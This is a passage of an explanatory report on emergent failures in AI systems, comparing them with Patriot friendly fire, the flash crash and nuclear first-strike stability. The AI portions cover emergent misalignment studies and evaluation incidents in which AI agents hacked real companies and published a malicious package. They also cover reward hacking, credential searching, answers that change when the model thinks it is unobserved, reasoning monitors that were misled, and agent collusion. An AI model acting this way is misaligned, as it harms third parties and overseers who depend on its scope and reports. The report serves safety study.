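This is good evidence that the structure exists beforehand and helps to cause the effect. But the deletion also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was meant to learn, so Nadaf can't tell whether the deletion removed misalignment in particular or the model's whole ability to portray a bad character. The original control also did not work in this model, which seems to me a more serious problem for the persona account. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and versions trained on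 the same code with an educational framing did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Only a finer measurement of the first training step showed a difference in the expected direction.

Zhang and colleagues found weak support for the forgetting account. Across questions, the harmlessness scores of misaligned models had a correlation of about 0.3 with those of the model before any safety training. They also tried several training schedules to see if a model could learn the narrow lesson without the broad harm, but none did clearly better. In most cases, the better a model learned the bad examples, the more misaligned it became elsewhere.

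The effect is partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterward. This would help a developer choose which questions to test, but it would not replace the tests.

### Repair after training

Fixing a misaligned model is harder than preventing the problem. Deleting the persona subspace from a model that had already learned the bad advice removed only about 36% of the misalignment, Nadaf found. Editing the weights did not work either, and after one edit, about 97% of the pattern re-formed in the part of the network that Nadaf had cleared.

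Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three small models separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then looked for the attention heads (components that move information between words) that contributed most to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 42% to 11% in the sports model. These figures come from only nine prompts.

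Another approach is to find the training examples responsible. Reddy and colleagues calculated how each example would change the model's weights and compared this with the change that the model's own harmful answers would cause. Given one insecure and one secure piece of code, the method ranked the insecure one as closer to the harmful answers 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model, compared with 50% for guessing. This could help an investigator after the fact, but it needs samples of the harmful behaviour, so it would not have warned anyone in 2025.

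Some repairs only hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which repaired models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained a particular trigger.

### One label for several kinds of harm

Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, whereas most studies report a single misalignment rate. The behaviours are deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination, discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content, hostility to humans, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In November 2026 they published results for eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They excluded test questions about the subject of the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice could not score as misaligned just for giving more of it.

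For each behaviour, they measured how much fine-tuning raised the rate of harm, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, the shift is (r′ − r)/(1 − r). A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The table shows the results for five of the models, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
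|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B look almost equally affected overall, but Gemma became more deceptive and Qwen produced more dangerous content. Gemma-4-31B looks nearly unaffected on the average alone. Deception was already common in these models before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70%, so a shift of 0.43 is a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

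After training on the insecure-code dataset, the eight models averaged 0.00 on those eight questions, while discrimination rose by 0.18. A developer who repeated the famous test on these models would have concluded that nothing had changed. Susceptibility was not clearly related to model size, and one recent model barely changed. That may reflect progress, but Domingues and colleagues suspect their fine-tuning method reached less of that model's unusual architecture. They also trained each combination only once and relied on AI judges, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

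### Agents that entered real systems

Developers test how dangerous a model could be as a hacker by asking it to break into a mock target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. In several of these exercises in 2026, models broke into real organisations, although nobody had trained them to misbehave.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says this news led the company to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January. On 5 August Meta disclosed a similar breach, which Reuters' *Meta AI model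 hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes to a testing partner's error that gave the model internet access. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) identifies Irregular as the firm running that test. Irregular had also built the exercises in Anthropic's three July cases.

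Anthropic has published the most detail. It told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The repository removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

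In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had false information about where they were. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement after experiments, mostly on Mythos 5. Investigators showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which labelled 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1% of it as real in its written reasoning.

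The investigators also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope worked 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, and 40% if it came three steps earlier.

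Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way favoured continuing and pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond winning the exercise. The open connection was an isolated fault that engineers could find and close. The models' behaviour was an emergent failure in the stricter sense, because Anthropic looked for a single root cause in their training but found none.

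Anthropic had seen milder versions of this failure and had described them when it released earlier models. This one was more severe, and the tests before release gave no warning of that. Anthropic had never set a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who ran 1,000 exercises would have about a 4% chance of seeing even one such incident. Yet when Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The behaviour was probably rare mainly because those circumstances seldom arose.

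Detection was slow. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement. Its first search missed the January incident. A later search covered 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

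The remedies so far are partial. In the rebuilt scenario, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, but only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This makes the result hard to apply to real systems. Sealing off the tests will help but cannot fully solve the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions when the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

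These incidents fall between laboratory tests and ordinary use. The victims were real, but the models had been told to attack something and were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. This is less reassuring for armed forces, because some of their users would ask for one.

### Cheating and reward-seeking

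Agents also cheat on much more ordinary tasks, getting credit in ways that the person who set the task would not accept. Even if an agent cheated on only 1% of tasks, independently, it would have a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

Anthropic has described related behaviour in its own models. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices, a practice it had earlier called unethical. Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer's processes to search for users' credentials.

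Cheating is the least surprising of these failures. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, and developers have long known that a model can score well in ways they did not intend, which they call reward hacking. They can fix or remove the training tasks that reward it, as Anthropic is trying to do, but the company warns that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. It may also lead to broader misbehavior. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which reward hacking, including in a company's real training tasks, led to emergent misalignment.

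A model that cheats on one task may have learned only a trick for that task. It would be more worrying if it had learned to look for whatever its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can rarely distinguish the two, because graders usually reward what users want. A model that had learned the more general strategy would do well on any test where it could work out what the grader rewards, so its score would be weak evidence of how it behaves when nobody is grading.

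The Mythos 5 investigation found slight evidence that a model's answers can depend on who it expects to read them. When investigators asked the model about possible real-world harm, it acknowledged some harm 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note the operators would not see. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, and a change in what the model reports about its actions is weaker evidence than a change in the actions themselves.

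## Why are emergent failures harder to manage than isolated faults?

Engineers deal with an isolated fault, such as a broken pump, by finding the broken part, limiting the damage and replacing the part. Emergent failures are harder to manage for five reasons: there may be no faulty part to find, the behaviour may appear only in certain settings, many systems may share one weakness, events may move too fast for people to step in, and a repair may unintentionally change other behaviour. Most of these problems appeared in 2003 in the Patriot, an American air-defence system whose software was far simpler than a large AI model.

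### The Patriot shootdowns

Late on 22 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system identified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the jet an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

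The inquiry blamed the missing reply on a fault in the Tornado's IFF equipment, most likely a failed power supply, which triggered no cockpit warning. This was an isolated fault, and the RAF's reviewing commander recommended a modification so that every kind of failure would trigger the warning.

The inquiry listed seven other contributory factors, and the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the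 computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

In April another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by a US Army psychologist who studied both incidents, describes how a precaution taken after the first shootdown contributed to the second. Commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. Radar interference then produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

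The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three broader shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Air-defence systems shared little data with each other, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights.

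American Patriot units made only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The system looks more reliable when those two shootdowns are measured against all 41,000 flights, a rate of about one in 20,000. The other nine engagements were against ballistic missiles, none of which caused any damage or deaths, so switching off the automation would also have carried risks.

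### No faulty part to find

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. One of its two central ideas is interactive complexity. The *Normal Accidents* entry on PSNet, a US patient-safety website, defines this as a situation in which no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do.

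Complex systems can fail even when every part works. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software treated these signals as a sign of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early, so the spacecraft crashed. More reliable parts would not have helped, because the legs, software and engines had all met their specifications.

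Leveson and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system and that engineers must control it at that level. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis that Leveson supervised, applies this approach to the Tornado. Anyone who controls a dangerous process needs four things:

- a safety rule to enforce
- a way to act on the process
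- feedback about what is happening
- an accurate model of how the process works

Accidents happen most often when the controller's model of a process doesn't match the process itself. The Patriot crew could have held their fire, but the missing codes and communications left them with poor feedback, and they thought a missile was heading towards them.

Of the four requirements for controlling a large AI system, an accurate model of its behavior is the hardest to meet. Engineers could read the Patriot missile system's classification rules and tighten them. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for a large neural network, so neither its users nor its developers can reliably predict how it will respond to unfamiliar input. They can still limit what the system can do, which may be a more practical way to control it.

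### Behaviour that depends on the setting

Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks this degree of automation was reasonable for a nuclear war, in which commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely, so the same logic was dangerous there.

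Engineers can find a cracked part by examining it on a bench. A failure that depends on the setting may never appear there, because it needs a particular combination of circumstances. The loss of the Tornado required a dead IFF set, missing codes, poor communications and a flight path towards the battery, all at once. A setting with 20 features that can each be present or absent has more than a million possible combinations, and testers will see only a few of them.

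A low overall failure rate is weak evidence of how a model will behave in settings that the tests seldom included, as Anthropic's hacking tests showed. This problem is worse for general-purpose AI models than for single-purpose weapons because developers sell the models for use in many settings.

### Shared weaknesses

Engineers often protect against breakdowns by adding backups. Suppose a system has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million demands (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

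Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a weakness that they all share. That weakness disables all of them at once with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or once in 1,000 demands. This is a common-cause failure. With n safeguards, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

0.001 + 0.009ⁿ

The first term is the shared weakness, and the second is the chance that every safeguard fails for its own separate reason.

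| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

In this illustration the second safeguard helps a lot, but the third and fourth add almost nothing. Cutting the shared portion from 10% to 1% would do much more, lowering the risk with three safeguards to about one in 10,000.

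The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber O-rings, one to back up the other. In 1986 the failure of the primary ring led to the failure of the second. Leveson and colleagues add that the backup had made managers overconfident. The managers approved a cold-weather launch partly because they expected the shuttle to survive even if the primary ring failed.

Copying a large trained AI model costs very little, so an armed force might use one copy to summarise intelligence, a second to draft a plan and a third to check the plan. All three copies have the same blind spots, so they give less protection than three independent checks would. Using models from different companies should help, though how much depends on how similar their training data is.

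A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the system it monitors, as Anthropic found with monitors that relied on a model's mistaken reasoning. Nobody has published a figure for the share of failures that military AI systems have in common, so a "one in a million" estimate is suspect if it comes from multiplying separate failure rates.

### Speed, and the flash crash

The other central idea in Perrow's theory is tight coupling, which means that each step in a process must follow the last within a certain time, leaving little room to stop and think. The Patriot crew had little time to investigate before deciding what to do about the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence put it at about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) put it at less than ten seconds.

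Programs that react to one another can move faster still. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within little more than half an hour. The US financial regulators' joint report on this "flash crash" begins with an investment firm that wanted to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and began rapidly reselling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

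An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the futures stabilised and began to recover. The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which traded at absurd prices, as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The selling program was crude, and a price limit would have made it safer. But the speed of the collapse came from how the programs reacted to one another, and testing any one of them alone would not have shown this.

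### Groups of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the flash crash to support its warning that errors tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. It sorts failures between agents into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two logistics agents send the same truck to different places. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate even though their owners want them to compete or check each other. Collusion would especially damage safeguards in which one AI model reviews another's work.

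Hammond and colleagues also describe seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including feedback loops, hidden information, and networks in which a small change to a few agents alters the behaviour of the whole group. Developers test most AI systems in isolation, so the researchers recommend testing agents together in simulations and then checking how well the simulations match real use.

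This taxonomy is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't show how often these failures will occur. Groups of advanced agents were still rare when Hammond and colleagues wrote, and the flash crash involved much simpler programs. Language-model agents may handle unusual situations better than a fixed selling rule does, but they may also react to one another in less predictable ways.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, including risks from multiple agents. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. When they assumed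 practical, cost-effective precautions, their average estimates fell but stayed at 5% or more for every risk. The experts also rated national security among the most vulnerable sectors.

These estimates record what experts believed in late 2025, not measured frequencies. The threshold for a catastrophe was also uneven, since either a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths counted. A 5% risk from interacting agents could therefore mostly reflect fears of a financial crash. The study is stronger evidence that experts take the problem seriously than it is evidence of how likely a military disaster is.

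### Repairs that change other behaviour

Retraining a model to remove one unwanted behavior can change its answers on other subjects, whereas replacing a power supply does not alter the radar next to it. Emergent misalignment is an extreme example of such a side effect. Tests that a model passed before retraining are therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

Perrow thought that added safeguards could cause new kinds of accidents by making a system more complicated. The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* mentions Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. In a smaller example, the order to keep Patriot launchers on standby gave commanders a second look, but it also meant that an order to get ready could set off a launch.

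The Army later wrote new software to correct many of the problems that the war had exposed. Hawley reports that when soldiers tried it in an operational test, simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The crews' training had not kept up with the changes. Tests before the war had shown similar problems, but Patriot's developers and testers had often dismissed this emergent failure as a set of isolated training issues to fix later, and they mostly never fixed them.

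### Are such accidents inevitable?

Perrow called accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems "normal", meaning that they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely. Hawley applies the term to the Patriot shootdowns.

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations pay close attention to small failures, keep their staff highly skilled and let the people closest to a problem act on it. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

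Leveson and colleagues criticise both sides. Airliners rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, although Perrow placed aviation and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone technologies. They argue that complexity and coupling depend largely on design. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. This is a good answer to the claim that accidents are inevitable. It also means that armed forces that adopt AI to act faster may be giving up some of the time that keeps them safe.

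The high-reliability studies have a different weakness, which is that they covered organisations with nearly complete technical knowledge of their work and slowly changing technology. Researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, and the carriers could cancel flights in bad weather. An armed force that keeps adopting new AI models lacks both that knowledge and that stability, and in war it may be unable to postpone operations. According to Hawley, Patriot units don't qualify as high-reliability organisations, and their crews change jobs before they become fully proficient.

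Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because the organisations had strict discipline, ample money and strong reasons to avoid accidents. Sagan's *Limits of safety* still reports previously unknown near-accidents. Backup devices often introduced hidden common-cause failures, trouble in one system spread quickly to others, and the organisations' interests limited what they learned.

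One of Sagan's cases is a B-52 bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 with four hydrogen bombs on board. It had been monitoring the early-warning radar there so that commanders could tell a real attack on the radar from a broken communications link. If the crash had destroyed the radar or set off a bomb, commanders might have mistaken it for the attack that the bomber was there to confirm.

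Sagan concludes, in a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the military did worse overall than people knew, but better than they "should have reasonably expected". Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near-accidents could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. It is impossible to tell which from the record, because nobody knows how many more failures would have turned each incident into a disaster.

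Backups can still reduce risk. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn writes that Sagan's arguments about adding guards at nuclear plants show that the number of guards needs careful thought, but not that more guards would bring no benefit. The calculation above supports Bunn, since the second safeguard cut the risk about ninefold despite the shared weakness.

### Patches and circuit breakers

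Some emergent failures in AI will probably be easier to study, and perhaps to fix, than those in older systems. Mechanics have to visit every tank in a fleet to replace a cracked part, but the developer of an AI model used in a thousand offices can correct it once and send the new version to all of them. Investigators can also replay an AI failure many times and change one detail each time, which they can't do with a mistake by an exhausted missile crew.

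But a bad update spreads as easily as a good one. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. If each monthly update to a military model had a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw that testing missed, the chance of at least one such flaw in a year would be 46%. Releasing updates to a few users first would limit the damage, but the other users would have to wait longer for fixes to existing flaws.

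Circuit breakers can stop a failure before anyone understands it, which makes them especially useful against emergent failures. The five-second pause during the 2010 flash crash worked because one exchange could stop all trading in the futures and the halt did little harm. Similarly, an aircraft carrier can let any sailor call off a landing because the plane can usually go round again safely.

Air defence has no equally safe way to pause. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. They launched no more missiles in that war. But Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval, and that the restriction did no harm only because, luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down.

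## Could AI make nuclear forces vulnerable to a first strike?

If AI could locate a rival's hidden missiles, the rival might lose its ability to retaliate after a first strike, and both governments would have more reason to strike first in a crisis. The most detailed technical studies find such a breakthrough unlikely for large arsenals. But a tracking system that usually works and occasionally fails completely creates a risk that the standard calculations don't include. Governments may also react as if a breakthrough had happened when it had not.

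### Counting what survives

How much a government loses by striking first depends mainly on how many enemy weapons survive to hit back. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) used this idea in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, written for RAND, to compare what a government would lose by striking first with what it could lose by waiting and risking an enemy first strike. They found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. They also warned that simply cutting the number of weapons might reduce stability, because the types of weapon and how each side bases them matter more than the total.

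Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, gives a version short enough to work through. Each side has M missiles with m warheads apiece. The attacker aims a fraction f of its warheads at the enemy's missiles and the rest at "value targets", such as cities and industry. Each warhead aimed at a missile destroys it with probability p. Then:

A = (1 − f)mM

R = mM(1 − p)^(fm)

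In Canavan's model, A is the number of warheads that hit the victim's value targets, and R is the number the victim has left to fire back. Canavan converts these into damage scores between 0 and 1, which are 1 − e^(−kR) for the attacker and 1 − e^(−kA) for the victim, where 1/k is roughly the number of value targets. Dividing the attacker's score by the victim's gives a stability index. A government gains little by striking first if the index is close to 1, but has a strong incentive to strike if it is much lower.

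If each side has 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, 70% of the warheads are aimed at missiles, p = 0.6 and there are 1,000 value targets, then A is 900 and R is about 438. The cost of striking first is 0.35 and the cost of striking second is 0.59, so the index is about 0.6. Canavan's full formula also counts the damage that each side fails to inflict, but this hardly changes the result. With only one warhead per missile, the index rises to about 1, because the attacker must use at least one warhead for every warhead it destroys.

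AI affects this calculation mostly through p. For a mobile missile, p is the chance of finding it multiplied by the chance of destroying it once found, so better tracking raises p just as a better weapon does. In Canavan's results for three-warhead missiles, the index is about 1 when p is 0.4 and falls to about 0.25 when p is high.

Missile defences can reduce retaliation further. A defence that can stop ten warheads hardly matters against a full attack, but it might stop all the warheads that survive a successful first strike. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences on either side would generally erode stability, although a small system against accidental launches might not.

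### Finding launchers and submarines

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that can move between hiding places, so an attacker would have to keep tracking a launcher after finding it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a scenario in which satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes and long-range drones help to fill the gaps. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 1,800 square kilometres 24 minutes after a satellite saw it, compared with about 113 square kilometres after six minutes.

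In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained how AI might help an attacker find mobile missile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can analyze. Developers can train image-recognition models on photographs of the launchers that China parades through Beijing. Most unclassified studies assume that an attacker would use nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. If AI shrank that area by orders of magnitude, an attacker could target many more launchers with the same arsenal.

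The people who operate the weapons also leave digital traces. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. Their paper, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), notes that a smartphone can exchange up to 200 fields of data with a mobile-phone mast, and that data brokers sell some of this information. AI could search this data for the daily routines of missile crews.

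Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mostly on sound. An AI system might combine faint signals from sonar, from magnetic detectors that respond to steel hulls, and from satellites that look for a submarine's wake on the surface. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect a submarine heading for the open ocean. An underwater drone might then follow it.

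From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through chokepoints. But according to Winter-Levy, it never came close to being able to destroy them all.

### The case that hiding is getting harder

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that nuclear forces are losing their protection. States have traditionally protected their weapons by hardening them, as in concrete silos, or by concealing them. More accurate missiles undercut hardening, and better remote sensing undercuts concealment. Lieber and Press concluded that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

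A recent attack supports part of this argument. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from civilian trucks parked near five Russian airbases, one of them about 4,300 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. However, bombers on an airfield are much easier to find than submerged submarines.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) extends the argument to a country with a large lead in AI. To disarm a rival, an attacker must prevent it from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost, more than physics, has prevented this. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the rival can add missiles for less than the attacker must spend to intercept them. If AI-assisted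 engineering cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the attacker would have the cost advantage.

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. An attacker could then afford large constellations of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

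The evidence for a tenfold cut in cost is weak. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which devote 28% to 48% of their spending to research and development and another 21% to 22% to administration and sales. Even if AI eliminated all of these expenses, production would still account for 31% to 51% of the original cost, so the total would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production and components. As an example of a component that could be made more cheaply, Pimpale cites a satellite navigation device that can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

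Some scientists also doubt that submarines can stay hidden. *Transparent Oceans?*, a study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues for the Australian National University, warned that future detection technology may be impossible to counter.

### Why a disarming strike remains hard

An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces at almost the same moment. Missing even one submarine could be disastrous, since it may carry as many as 200 warheads. Cutting the rival's communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may instruct the captain to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to ensure a response even if an attack killed its leaders.

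*Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT thesis by MacDonald, simulated constellations of radar satellites and found that tracking mobile launchers would take at least 50 satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. That cost estimate may already be too high, since launch costs have fallen. Countermeasures are a bigger obstacle than cost, because they would also work against a cheap constellation. A state can hang netting over roads or build decoy vehicles, and in wartime it can attack the satellites. It can also make its launchers faster, since doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area in which it might be.

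Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's missiles persistently, but thought their survival was not guaranteed because the United States had so many warheads to use against them. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argued that other researchers had implicitly assumed that states would operate their launchers badly, and that simple operational changes would be enough to keep the launchers survivable today.

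Physics limits how much better software can help find submarines. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that algorithms can extract only so much information from noisy data. Submarine detectors face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as missile-warning systems. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in 40 million square kilometres of ocean, which a navy divides into 400,000 squares, each ten kilometres across. A detector that spots 90% of submarines and gives a false alarm in one empty square in 1,000 would report nine real submarines and about 400 false ones. AI could reduce the false alarms, but the other side could create more with decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

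Most underwater drones have low endurance and cannot communicate over long distances without revealing themselves. If a drone could report only once an hour, a submarine moving at ten knots could be anywhere within an area of about 1,100 square kilometres by the next report.

The ocean is also changing. Temperature and salinity affect how sound travels, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that a warming climate will alter how likely navies are to detect a submarine and from how far away. A model trained on old recordings could therefore lose accuracy without its users realising.

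Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them. Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", seas near home that they can guard with ships, aircraft and mines, and where sensors are easier to install and maintain than across a distant ocean. The main threat to these submarines is American attack submarines, whose number in the Atlantic and Pacific fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for 20 years and beyond.

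Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that feature most in this debate and concluded that only one could improve detection, the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for submarines without emitting sound. Sanchez expects this improvement to be gradual and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. This conflicts with Pimpale's plan, which begins with radar and laser satellites, because making those sensors cheaper will not help much if they cannot reliably find submarines.

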